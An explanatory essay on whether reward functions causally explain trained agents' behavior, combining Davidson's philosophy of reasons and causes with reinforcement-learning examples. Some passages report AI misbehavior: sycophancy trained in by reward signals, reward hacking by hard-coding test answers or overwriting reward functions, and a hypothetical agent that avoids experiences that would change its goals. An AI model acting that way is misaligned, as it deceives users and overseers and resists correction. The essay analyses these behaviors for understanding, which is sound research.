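# Do reward functions explain why a trained agent acts as it does, or only rationalize it?

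## What it means to explain an agent's behavior by a reward function

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state an agent can be in or each action it can take. In reinforcement learning, which is used to train many game-playing programs, robots and chatbots, an algorithm adjusts the agent by trial and error until its actions tend to collect high numbers. People also use reward functions to explain behavior after the fact. They might say that a robot took the left path because it weights speed above safety. Such an explanation is faithful if it names what produces the behavior, so that changing that thing would change the behavior as the explanation implies. It is a rationalization if the reason fits the action but did not produce it. Because the same sentence could be either, it takes some work to tell which it is.

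Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) give a typical example in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained four agents to drive on a simulated highway, each with different rewards. The agent they called the Good Citizen earned 8 points for being in the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up, while Fast and Furious earned 1, 5 and 8. Every agent lost 3 points for a crash, which ended the run. The researchers showed people moments from these drives above a bar chart of how much future reward of each type the agent predicted for each available action. A tall "speed up" bar for the chosen action suggests that the agent chose it for the speed reward. Septon and colleagues endorse this reading, writing that the technique "reflects the intentions of an agent". The bars helped people identify each agent's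 priorities.

Suppose someone watches Fast and Furious accelerate out of the right-hand lane and says it did so because its reward function gives speed a weight of 8 and the right-hand lane a weight of 1. This could be a claim about how the engineers set up the training, how the car drives, or what happens inside its network while it decides. The first claim is true, since the engineers wrote those weights into the training script, but the other two don't follow from the weights.

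### The vocabulary, in a corridor of seven cells

A corridor has seven cells in a row, with the entrance at cell 1 and the far end at cell 7. An agent starts in cell 4 and moves one cell left or right at each step. In training there is always a piece of cheese in cell 7. (This is a one-dimensional relative of Cheese in the Corner, an environment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) where a mouse trains on a reward for cheese and a second reward function, which plays no part in training, scores it for reaching the corner.)

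The state is the agent's situation, here its own cell and the cell of the cheese. The actions are left and right. The policy is the trained system's rule for turning what it observes into probabilities over actions. In the corridor, the policy could be just a list with one entry per cell, each giving the probability of moving right. In a chatbot, the policy is a network with billions of parameters.

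Designers often build the reward out of parts. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example: a driver trades off following distance, speed, staying away from the curb, not changing lanes too often, and so on. They wrote the reward of a state s as

R(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) is a list of features, numbers that each measure one thing about the state, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. The weights are what people have in mind when they talk of an agent's priorities. They are harder to write down than one might think, and Abbeel and Ng admitted that although they could drive, they could not confidently specify weights for driving well.

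The corridor has two features. "On the cheese" is 1 when the agent shares a cell with the cheese and 0 otherwise, and "at the far end" is 1 when the agent is in cell 7 and 0 otherwise. The designers care only about cheese, so they set w = (1, 0). Because the cheese is always in cell 7 during training, the two features always have the same value.

Reward is what a state pays on the spot. Value is the total reward the agent can expect from a state onward, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, usually shrinks each later reward according to how long it takes to arrive:

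V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …],

where s₀ is the present state, s₁ the next one, and E stands for the average over whatever chance there is in the world and in the policy. Take γ = 0.9, and let a run end at the cheese. An agent that walks straight right from cell 4 arrives after three steps, which makes its expected total 0.9³, or 0.729. If it steps left first and then turns round, it arrives after five steps and the total falls to about 0.590. Cells 3 and 5 both pay nothing, so reward alone cannot favor either move. Value does.

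"Because of its weights" is therefore a looser explanation than it sounds, since weights affect a choice only through value, and value also depends on how the world is laid out. Septon and colleagues saw this when they moved from the highway to the video game Ms. Pacman. Their reward gave 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 or more for a ghost, yet the agent trained on it concentrated on normal pills because the maze is full of them. To find out what their agents preferred, the researchers had to watch them play several full games.

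The agent's estimates of value can also be wrong. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained an agent for a small strategy game and found that it often predicted heavy penalties for damage to friendly forts when it was attacking an enemy, though nothing in the reward function called for those penalties. They traced the predictions to the learning algorithm, which had formed its estimates while the agent was still trying moves at random.

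Training uses rewards to change the policy. At first, the corridor agent might move left or right with equal probability in every cell. It sometimes reaches the cheese by chance and receives a reward of 1. The algorithm then makes the moves that led there slightly more likely. After enough runs, the agent always moves right. Chatbots are trained in a similar way, as OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model writes responses to a prompt, each response is rated using reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

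### Three claims behind one "because"

"The agent went right because of its reward for cheese" can mean at least three things.

A reward explanation can be a training claim, meaning that the reward used in training shaped the policy into what it is. This claim supports a conditional about training: if the cheese had been in cell 1 throughout, the same algorithm would have produced an agent that goes left. The claim would be false of a network that happened to go right from every cell before its first update, because the cheese would not have caused that behavior.

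Explaining an agent's behavior by a reward function can be a claim about behavior, that the agent acts as if it pursued the reward. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues that makes this claim fairly precise. Under this definition, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing for this goal" predicts its choices well. A mouse that persistently heads for the cheese scores high and one that wanders at random scores low, regardless of what is happening in its head.

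Explaining an agent's behavior by a reward function can also mean claiming that something inside the agent encodes the reward and that the agent's choices depend on that encoding. Both conditions are necessary, because an encoding that no later computation uses would not explain the action.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made nearly the same distinctions in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Their "base objective" is the standard that training uses to select a model. The "behavioral objective" is the one the model's behavior appears to optimize. The "mesa-objective" is one that the model represents and uses to search among its options. The mesa-objective is a narrower notion than the mechanism claim, which requires only an encoding that choices depend on, whether or not the model searches.

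The first two claims can be true while the third is false. Suppose the trained policy is only the list mentioned above, and every entry says "right". The training claim holds because rewards for cheese produced those entries. The behavior claim holds because the best possible cheese-seeker would make the same moves in the training corridor. But the third claim fails because nothing in the list represents cheese or reward, so nobody could make this agent care less about cheese except by changing the moves themselves.

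Suppose the same training had produced an agent that stores the weights (1, 0) and a map of the corridor. At cell 4, it calculates that going right is worth 0.729 and going left 0.590, and it chooses the direction with the higher value. If its stored weight on cheese were changed to −1, it would stop heading for cell 7. All three claims are true of this agent, but an observer would see the same walk from both agents as long as the cheese stays where it is.

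Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the distinction between these claims with an everyday example. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, and a person designed it to do that, but the cap is not running any procedure for keeping water in. The training claim can also be true when the behavior claim is false. In the same paper, they offer evolution as a loose analogy. Natural selection shaped human brains by reproductive success, but some people decide not to have children, so the behavior claim is false at least for them.

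The highway-driving agents fall somewhere between the list and the planner. Septon and colleagues built the network with a separate output for each kind of reward, and the agent chooses by adding these outputs together, so the values charted as bars help determine the choice. Most reward explanations don't have this connection to the agent's choice. But the bars show learned predictions of future reward, not the 8, 5 and 1 in the training script, and the design doesn't explain how the network computes them.

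Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either the behavioral or the mechanistic approach can measure goals objectively. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They argue that the answer depends on which goals the observer thought to write into the model, so a high score only shows that the model fits the system. This doesn't undermine the behavior claim, which is only about fit. The worry is more serious for the mechanism claim, because someone who looks inside an agent for "the cheese reward" has also decided in advance what to look for.

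### Who gives these explanations, and what a wrong one costs

Designers mostly make training claims. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. This explains the behavior by the relative weights of the reward signals. It doesn't imply that the model contains a desire for approval.

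Auditors tend to want an explanation that identifies the mechanism behind the behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a project of OpenAI and the AI testing group Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model acts on its beliefs about what its grading process will reward. They distinguish this from merely exploiting a reward. Much like the list of "right" entries, a coding model might collect reward "without ever reasoning about the reward process", for example by learning to mark every difficult test as one to skip.

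Users explain agents' behavior by purposes even when no theory prompts them to. One participant in the strategy-game study by Anderson and colleagues, which excluded computer science students, wrote that the agent "valued" future damage to its allies as a large negative. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 54 people explain 14 driving scenes and another 382 judge the explanations. The judges found an explanation better and more trustworthy the more it seemed to invoke a purpose, and people mentioned the mental states of self-driving cars as readily as those of human drivers. These ratings measure how appealing an explanation is, so one based on a reward function that merely fits the behavior would presumably have scored just as well.

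Specialists also conflate these claims. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, holds that once a reward function is split into comprehensible types, "it is sufficient to look at the type of reward" the agent seeks to maximize to understand its choice. By saying that the agent "seeks" to maximize a reward, the survey moves from how engineers divided up the training reward to what motivates the agent, without an argument connecting the two.

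Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines explainable AI as an agent revealing the causes of its own decisions or another agent's, so it includes agents that explain themselves. He also draws two lessons from psychology that apply whoever gives the explanation. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than some particular alternative, and they expect to hear one or two causes picked from a great many. "It weights speed above safety" meets both expectations, since it gives a single cause for going left rather than right, but meeting them is no evidence that the cause is the right one.

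Mistaking an explanation that fits an agent's behavior for its cause does harm. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, caution that plausible but invalid rationalizations can raise people's trust in an agent when nothing about how it decides justifies it. The mistake also leads to wrong predictions. Anyone who thinks the list-driven corridor agent is after cheese will expect it to turn round when the cheese moves to cell 2, but it will walk the other way.

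A wrong explanation can also lead developers to fix the wrong thing. OpenAI, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One plausible explanation was a general internet trend. Another was the instruction behind ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which asked for playful language and accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Someone who accepted the second explanation without looking further would have withdrawn the personality and expected the mentions to stop. OpenAI instead compared outputs on the same training tasks with and without the creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. By then the habit had spread to answers given without the Nerdy instruction, and GPT-5.5, which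 never launched with that personality, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI removed the reward signal and also filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it did both, we can't tell from later behavior how much the reward contributed, so the evidence for the reward's role is the comparison of outputs. That comparison is strong evidence that the reward trained the habit, but it leaves open whether anything in the model amounts to a liking for goblins.

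Checking a reward explanation starts from the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that a reason can fit an action without causing it. The first step is to ask whether reward enters the agent's decisions at all. The next is to find which other reward weights fit the same behavior, which is the concern of inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from what an agent does), and which of these still fit in situations where they predict different actions. Tests in small agents and in language models then check whether an internal representation of the goal drives the action. The last steps are to examine the agent's own account of its reasons and to ask whether a reliable pattern in behavior could count as a cause with no reward inside the agent.

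## Why a reason that fits an action may not be its cause

The argument comes from Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson used "rationalization" for any explanation that gives the agent's own reason for acting, and he held that such explanations are causal. A true rationalization in his sense is therefore a faithful explanation, which is nearly the opposite of the everyday sense, in which the reason merely fits the action. To avoid confusion, rationalization in Davidson's sense can be called "explanation by reasons".

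### The view that reasons are not causes

Suppose Gilbert kneels because he has decided to propose to Gertrude. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, many philosophers in 1963 would have denied that the decision caused the kneeling. Ludwig Wittgenstein had attacked the view that reasons cause actions in the 1930s. In *Reasons and First-Person Authority*, Schroeder names Elizabeth Anscombe, Peter Winch and A. I. Melden among the defenders of Wittgenstein's alternative, which prevailed in the 1960s.

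They thought that a reason makes an action intelligible by showing what action it is. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm as he nears a turn. Someone who doesn't know the custom sees only an arm going up. Once she learns that he means to signal, she sees the movement as signaling, and it makes sense given the turn, the other drivers and the rules of the road. Melden saw no need to ask what caused the arm to rise. He called causal explanations "wholly irrelevant to the understanding we seek", a claim that Davidson quotes and disputes.

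Several arguments supported this view. A reason justifies an action, at least in the agent's eyes, but a cause such as a spark doesn't justify the fire it starts. People also seem to know their own reasons without gathering evidence, whereas they need evidence to learn what started a fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Anscombe held that agents know the purpose of their movements "without observation". Melden also worried that if desires cause what people do, people are helpless victims of events inside them.

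The most prominent argument of the period, in the judgment of Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, was the logical connection argument. It goes like this:

1. A cause and its effect must be distinct, as David Hume required, so that neither follows logically from the other. A rock's flight and a window's breaking meet this condition, since someone could describe the flight completely without mentioning the breakage.
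2. A full statement of a reason mentions the action it is a reason for. The driver wants to signal and believes that raising his arm is a way of signaling. Without any mention of signaling, this would no longer be his reason for signaling.
3. The connection between the reason and the action is therefore logical.
4. So the reason cannot be a cause of the action.

Moya (1998), in *Reason and Causation in Davidson's Theory of Action Explanation*, reconstructs the argument along these lines. The weak step is the inference from premises 1 and 2 to step 3. Hume requires the things themselves to be independent, but Cam (1978), in *The Logical Connection Argument*, points out that Melden and others took this to imply that the descriptions of those things must be independent too.

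### What "because" adds

Davidson agrees with his opponents that a reason shows an action in a favorable light. In his account, every explanation by reasons depends on a "primary reason", which consists of a pro-attitude toward actions with a certain property and a belief that this action, under a particular description, has that property. Pro-attitudes include desires, duties, moral principles and passing fancies. The agent doesn't have to think the action worth doing. Davidson imagines a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint who never believes it would be a good idea, even when he yields.

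The words "under a particular description" are needed because one action can have many descriptions. Someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action described in four ways. Wanting to turn on the light is a reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler, even though the two are the same action.

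A primary reason fits an action when the agent, given his attitude and belief, could see something in favor of it. Davidson denies that this is enough to explain the action. A man may want to lose weight and think exercise will work, yet exercise only to keep a friend company. Melden's driver could know that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, yet raise his arm to wave at someone across the street. Each man has a reason that fits his action but doesn't act because of it.

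Davidson gives the example of a woman who poisons Charles and wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Both motives fit the poisoning equally well. She may sincerely name the kinder one as her reason and be mistaken, which is possible only if explaining an action takes more than finding a motive that fits it. Psychologists have since studied this kind of mistake in experiments.

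Outsiders can also mistake a reason that fits an action for its cause, even when the reason is a good one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she does so because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks.

According to Davidson, the poisoner's real motive differs from the other one in that it caused the poisoning. He argues by elimination. Both motives fit the poisoning, so fit can't distinguish them, and he thinks that a causal account "alone promises to give an account" of how reasons and actions connect. His argument is therefore weaker if a rival account can also explain that connection.

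Davidson argues that beliefs and desires can be causes even though they are standing conditions, not events. His reason is that people often cite standing conditions as causes, as when they say a plate broke because it had a crack, although something must also have knocked it. In the driver's case, noticing the turn coming up corresponds to the knock.

### Davidson's reply to the logical connection argument

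Davidson argues that causation holds between events, however we describe them, while logical connections hold between descriptions. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, but A still caused B. Similarly, calling an injury a burn describes it by its cause, but the injury and the heat are still two things. The first premise of the logical connection argument has to be about events and the second about descriptions, so step 3 doesn't follow.

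Davidson rejects the stronger claim that wanting to turn on the light simply means being disposed to do whatever one believes will turn it on. On that view, the want would entail flipping the switch, much as "it is water-soluble and someone put it in water" entails "it dissolved". Davidson replies that even solubility explains a little, since not everything dissolves in water, though a particular crystalline structure would explain far more. He also denies that a single test defines a want, as one does solubility, because people also show a want in their feelings and in actions for which it isn't the reason.

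Others objected that causal explanations depend on laws and that no strict laws connect motives with deeds. Davidson agrees that there are no such strict laws, but he argues that someone who sees a rock hit a window can know what broke it without being able to predict which blows break which windows. He thinks some law must cover the case when a motive causes a deed, though it may use quite different terms, perhaps neurological or chemical ones.

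This answer raises a problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action illustrates with an example from Fred Dretske. A soprano's singing shatters a glass. The glass breaks because of the pitch and volume, and it would have broken whatever the lyrics meant. If the laws behind human action are purely neurological, it is hard to see how what a person wants affects what they do any more than the meaning of the lyrics affects the glass. Davidson's critics think he never solved this problem satisfactorily.

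### Causing an action in the wrong way

Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", Davidson argued that fit and causation together are still not enough. In one case, which he took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man wanted this death and his desire caused it, yet it seems wrong to say that he killed the victim intentionally. To rule out such cases, David Armstrong had proposed that the events must follow, at least roughly, the route the agent had in mind, which here ran from trigger to bullet to wound.

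Davidson wasn't sure whether this would deal with unusual causal chains outside the agent, and he thought it hopeless for those inside. For example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This want and this belief so unnerve him that he loosens his hold. They fit the action and cause it, but he neither chose to let go nor did so intentionally.

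Philosophers call such cases deviant, or wayward, causal chains. Ruling them out requires saying that the reason must cause the action "in the right way" and explaining what that way is. Davidson considers adding that the climber's attitudes must first make him want to loosen his hold, but the same question then arises about how this new want caused his hand to open. He wrote that he despaired of spelling out "the way in which attitudes must cause actions".

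Moya thinks the trouble comes from treating fit and causation as two separate conditions. He compares acting for a reason to drawing a conclusion. People can believe some premises and come to believe what follows from them, but they have inferred it only if they believe it because they see that it follows. Likewise, Moya argues, a reason explains an action only if the agent acts because he sees how the action connects with what he wants. The idea is attractive, but the climber seems able to meet this condition, since seeing exactly how a loosened grip would serve his wish may be what makes his hands shake.

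Davidson doesn't say what the right way is for a reason to cause an action, and Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. Davidson has explained at least part of it. Although causation doesn't separate intentional actions from accidents, it does distinguish a motive that affected what happened, such as the climber's wish, from one that didn't, such as whichever motive didn't move the poisoner.

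### Non-causal accounts today

Most philosophers of action now side with Davidson, but his challenge has answers. Capraru concedes this in *Why are people often rational?*, though he is a causalist himself. In his example, Amelie has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but she goes only to meet Carol. Carl Ginet would say that meeting Carol is her reason because she intends to meet Carol by making the trip. On his account, this intention accompanies the trip and need not cause it. George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal instead to the purpose of the trip, and they deny that purposes are a kind of cause.

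Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, finds another answer in an example Wittgenstein gave his class. Wittgenstein is walking along a river with a student named Taylor, who suddenly stretches out his arm and pushes him in. Taylor may have subconsciously hated Wittgenstein, or he may have been pointing at something. To decide, people would ask whether a church steeple was in view, whether Taylor had ever shown unfriendly feelings and whether he usually told the truth. On the view Queloz describes, the reason Taylor acted on is the one that makes best sense of everything he says and does, with special weight on the reason he sincerely gives.

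A causalist can accept all of this as evidence about causes. But the two views disagree about a case in which everything the poisoner ever says and does fits both of her motives. The Wittgensteinian seems bound to say that there is no fact about which one moved her, whereas for Davidson there is a fact, though nobody may ever discover it. Queloz takes a position between the two. He denies that reasons are causes, but he accepts that explanations by reasons are causal in a wide sense, because they cite features of a person that are associated with the causes of what she does.

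Part of the dispute is over what a reason is, and Glock, comparing Wittgenstein with Davidson, sees this as the real conflict. Davidson takes reasons to be states of mind. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, argues that they are facts. If a gardener waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine, then on Alvarez's view her reason is this fact about water. She has to be aware of the fact, but her awareness isn't her reason.

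Mistakes make this view harder to hold. In an example from Hieronymi's *Reasons for Action* (2011), Erin leaves a room because she thinks a meeting is over, but it isn't. The end of the meeting can't explain her leaving, since it hadn't happened, so her belief seems to explain it. Hieronymi offers a middle way, in which Erin takes the meeting to be over and for that reason settles the question of whether to leave. In settling it, she forms an intention, which she then carries out. Hieronymi admits to leaving the settling itself unanalyzed.

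These are serious objections to the claim that reasons are causes, but they weaken Davidson's contrast between having a reason and acting for that reason less. Whether the gardener's reason is a fact or a state of mind, she could know all about evaporation and yet water her garden at dusk only because she gets home late. Alvarez leaves open whether explanations by reasons are causal in some other sense.

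Capraru mainly objects that non-causal accounts make rational behavior a coincidence. People are more likely to do something if they have a reason to do it, and knowing their reasons helps others predict what they will do. We would expect this if reasons cause actions, and it is puzzling if they don't. Wilson treats a closely related regularity as a fundamental fact about agency. Capraru finds it hard to believe that human rationality is fundamental, since it comes and goes. He imagines that he is short of sleep and eats a whole meringue pie he had meant to share with dinner guests, then eats sensibly the next day because he has slept.

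He grants that his opponents would have a way to answer him if some hidden factor caused first the reason and then the action, without the reason causing anything. Until someone finds that factor, he thinks the causal view is more likely to be right. This argument is persuasive about people in general, but it can't show which reason caused a particular action. For example, it can't show which motive the poisoner acted on, because both are of a kind that often leads people to act.

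### Turning "because" into a test

The philosopher James Woodward gave an account of causation that is definite enough to check particular cases. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he proposed that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances. An intervention sets X from outside, in a way that can affect Y only through X. Forcing a barometer's needle down doesn't bring on a storm, so the needle doesn't cause storms, however well it predicts them. In notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard, X causes Y if there are two values x and x′ for which

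P(Y | do(X = x)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x′)),

where P is a probability and do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x, as opposed to merely finding it there.

Capraru applies this sort of test to Amelie. If she lost her reason to meet Carol but kept her reason to meet Steve, she would stay at home, other things being equal. Another of his examples shows that those other things include backup reasons. A shopper goes to the supermarket for discounted avocados, without thinking about the yogurt he is running out of. If the store had canceled the discount, he would have checked his list, noticed the yogurt and gone anyway. Removing his actual reason makes no difference to whether he goes, so a test of its influence would also have to remove the backup reason, by first stocking his fridge with yogurt.

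The same standard applies to the explanation that the robot took the left path because it weights speed above safety. Anyone who gives this explanation has to identify something that could have been different while the rest stayed the same. For a training claim, that factor is the reward in the training script, and the intervention is to repeat the training with a smaller reward for speed. For a mechanism claim, the factor is something inside the trained robot, and the intervention has to change it there. Retraining can't settle a mechanism claim, because it may alter the whole network at once. The behavior claim, that the robot acts as if it pursued speed, describes a pattern without identifying a cause. Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance may suggest that a reliable pattern is enough to justify saying "because", but that is a separate question.

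It must also be possible to identify the cause apart from the action. Suppose an observer infers the robot's weights from the paths it takes and has no other evidence that the weights exist. "It went left because of its weights" then explains about as much as "it dissolved because it is soluble". The observer can intervene only on the paths, and to identify a cause would need the counterpart of Davidson's crystalline structure.

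Showing that part of the network influences the robot's behavior doesn't confirm the explanation either, since damage to almost any part could change what the robot does. The explanation cites speed and safety, so it implies that with less weight on speed, the robot should take the right path when that path is slower but safer, and should still steer competently. Davidson thought that no single reason could predict an action, because a prediction requires the relative force of all the competing reasons. Reward weights are meant to provide those relative forces, so a reward explanation can make predictions that turn out to be wrong.

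Capraru's hidden common factor is speculative for people but a real possibility in a trained network. Training might produce an internal signal that tracks reward and, separately, a tendency to turn left, both triggered by the same camera image. The signal would then predict the turn perfectly without contributing to it. Testing whether the signal contributes would require changing it while keeping the image the same.

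Woodward's criterion doesn't solve the climber's problem. Without his wish the climber would have kept his grip, so the wish counts as a cause. The same problem could arise in a robot. Suppose the number stored for its speed weight is too large for its place in memory and corrupts the comparison between the paths, so that it always favors left. A smaller number would send the robot right. The speed weight therefore caused the left turn, but whether left was faster made no difference.

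Further interventions can expose this fault. If someone makes the right path the faster and safer one, a robot that really weighs speed against safety will switch to it, while the faulty one will keep going left. A similar test works for the climber. Suppose he had believed that only pulling a lever would drop his companion. He would have reached for the lever if he was acting on the wish, but would still have loosened his grip if he had lost his nerve. Each test rules out one wrong way for a reason to cause an action. Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what the right way is, and Woodward's criterion doesn't specify it.

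## Checking whether reward enters the agent's decisions or only its training

Suppose someone says the corridor agent went right because of its reward for cheese. The simplest way to test that explanation is to switch off the reward while the trained agent is running. For a large class of agents, this doesn't change their behavior, and we can see why from the equations.

### Where reward appears in the equations

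Policy-gradient methods are a family of training algorithms that adjust a policy directly. The simplest is REINFORCE, and a more elaborate one, PPO, is common in training chatbots. An agent trained this way picks an action a by drawing at random from its policy:

a ~ π(a | s, θ),

where s is what the agent observes and θ stands for the parameters of its network, the numbers that training adjusts. (People also call these the network's weights, but they are not the reward weights w.) After a run, REINFORCE updates the parameters once for each action the agent took:

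θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s, θ).

The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely in that situation. G is the total discounted reward that followed the action, and α is a small number that sets the overall pace of learning. So the reward scales the change in the parameters, and a negative total reverses it, but the reward doesn't appear in the line that picks the action.

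Suppose the agent in the corridor goes right from cell 4 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single parameter. At θ = 0, it is equally likely to go either way. It goes right and walks straight to the cheese, so G = 0.729. The gradient term is 1 − p = 0.5. With α = 0.5, θ rises by 0.5 × 0.729 × 0.5 ≈ 0.182, and p rises from 0.5 to about 0.545. If there had been no cheese, G would have been 0 and p would have stayed at 0.5. If the reward for the cheese had been −1, p would have fallen to about 0.455.

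Now freeze θ. For every situation s,

P(a | s, do(reward = 0)) = P(a | s, do(reward = 1)),

because the reward is not an input to anything that is still running. By Woodward's criterion, the reward signal is not a cause of what the frozen agent does next. A chatbot in ordinary use usually has no reward signal to switch off in the first place.

This test refutes the claim that the agent is responding to the reward signal, but the mechanism claim, that something inside the agent encodes the reward and drives its choices, needs other evidence. The corridor planner, with its stored weights and map, would also act the same if someone switched off the real reward, yet its choices depend on an encoding of that reward. Many algorithms, including PPO, also train a "critic" that predicts future reward and helps scale the training updates. The critic takes no part in picking actions, but it often shares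 layers with the policy, so features the network learned for predicting reward can influence which action the agent picks.

### What the training claim still explains

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When someone presses a key and a cursor moves, the keystroke is the triggering cause. The programmer's work is a structuring cause, since it explains why that key moves the cursor rather than, say, deleting a line.

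The corridor agent's observation that it is in cell 4 triggers its step to the right. The rewards it received in training are structuring causes of the step, because they explain why that observation leads to that movement. The training claim is therefore a causal explanation of why this agent goes right from cell 4 when one trained with the cheese in cell 1 goes left. It doesn't identify what is happening inside the agent as it moves, but developers can use it to see where they could have intervened, so OpenAI had good reason to look at its reward signals when its models kept mentioning goblins.

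Dretske wanted structuring causes to explain more than this. He held that if learning connects an inner state to a movement because the state indicates something, such as the presence of food, then what the state indicates helps explain the movement. In his view, this is how beliefs come to matter to behavior. If training had connected a cheese detector to the agent's steps because the detector indicated cheese, the cheese would help explain each step. An agent that is only a list of "right" entries has no such detector, although the same rewards produced it. So even on Dretske's view, which gives learning a large role in explaining behavior, one has to know which inner states the reward connected to which movements, as well as what the reward was.

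### Turner's argument and the replies to it

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner drew a more general conclusion from how reward works in training. He argued against the expectation that very capable agents trained by reinforcement learning would try to maximize their reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. The definition is behavioral, and he says such an agent needn't represent reward internally.

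Turner mainly argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these are seldom about reward. Someone who goes out for pizza is thinking about friends and about the shop being nearby, so a tasty bite strengthens those thoughts. Similarly, if a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, the presses strengthen the robot's routines for recognizing and picking up trash. The robot may later work out that the button changes its parameters, but Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, since training has never strengthened a plan for getting the button pressed. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which makes it much less tempting to treat reward as a goal.

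Turner responds to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors seeking red objects as much as it favors seeking reward. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he also cites evolution, which didn't give people the goal it selected for. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms find the policy with the most reward, but these theorems assume that the agent explores far more thoroughly than any real one could, including by trying fatal actions.

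Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He expects that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever leads to reward will tend to score higher than trying to do the task, so training will come to favor it. The disagreement depends on how often doing the task fails to earn the most reward during training. Christiano thought an agent would settle on the task only if doing it always earned the most reward in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave an example where it doesn't, since a model trained on human ratings can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like. Steven Byrnes replied that an agent might come to want the task early on and then, once it was capable enough, avoid experiences that would change what it wants. But he would have weakened Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily".

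Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, thought the paper already made the basic point. Turner objected that the paper calls the reward function an objective, when in his view it isn't one. This part of the dispute seems mostly about words, since both accept that reward affects behavior by changing parameters.

Christiano's objection is more substantial, but it doesn't imply that reward appears in the line that picks the action. He predicts what kind of policy training will find, and a policy could pursue reward only by using something it had learned about reward. The equations show that being trained with reward isn't enough to make an agent pursue it, but they don't rule out that some agent will. Turner later noted that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which have no built-in model of the world for planning.

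### Why pretrained language models changed Turner's mind

By 2025 language models were often "reward hacking", for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner (2025) replied that the term covers two behaviors. Reward optimization means trying to raise the reward itself, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum. Specification gaming means finding unintended solutions that score well, such as hard-coding the answer to each test. He thinks nearly all the reward hacking people had observed was specification gaming, which his 2022 essay wasn't about.

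He stands by his main claims that reward is not by definition the agent's goal, that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize the reward signal. But he withdraws one argument for the last claim, which was that reward-seeking would have to appear early in reinforcement learning to become an agent's main goal, and that early on the agent wouldn't know about reward. This may be true of a robot that starts from nothing, but a language model has learned to predict enormous amounts of human text, some of it about reward, before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore have thoughts about reward from the start, which training could strengthen.

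Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Besides the point about pretraining, he worries that models learn a stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and then act accordingly. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

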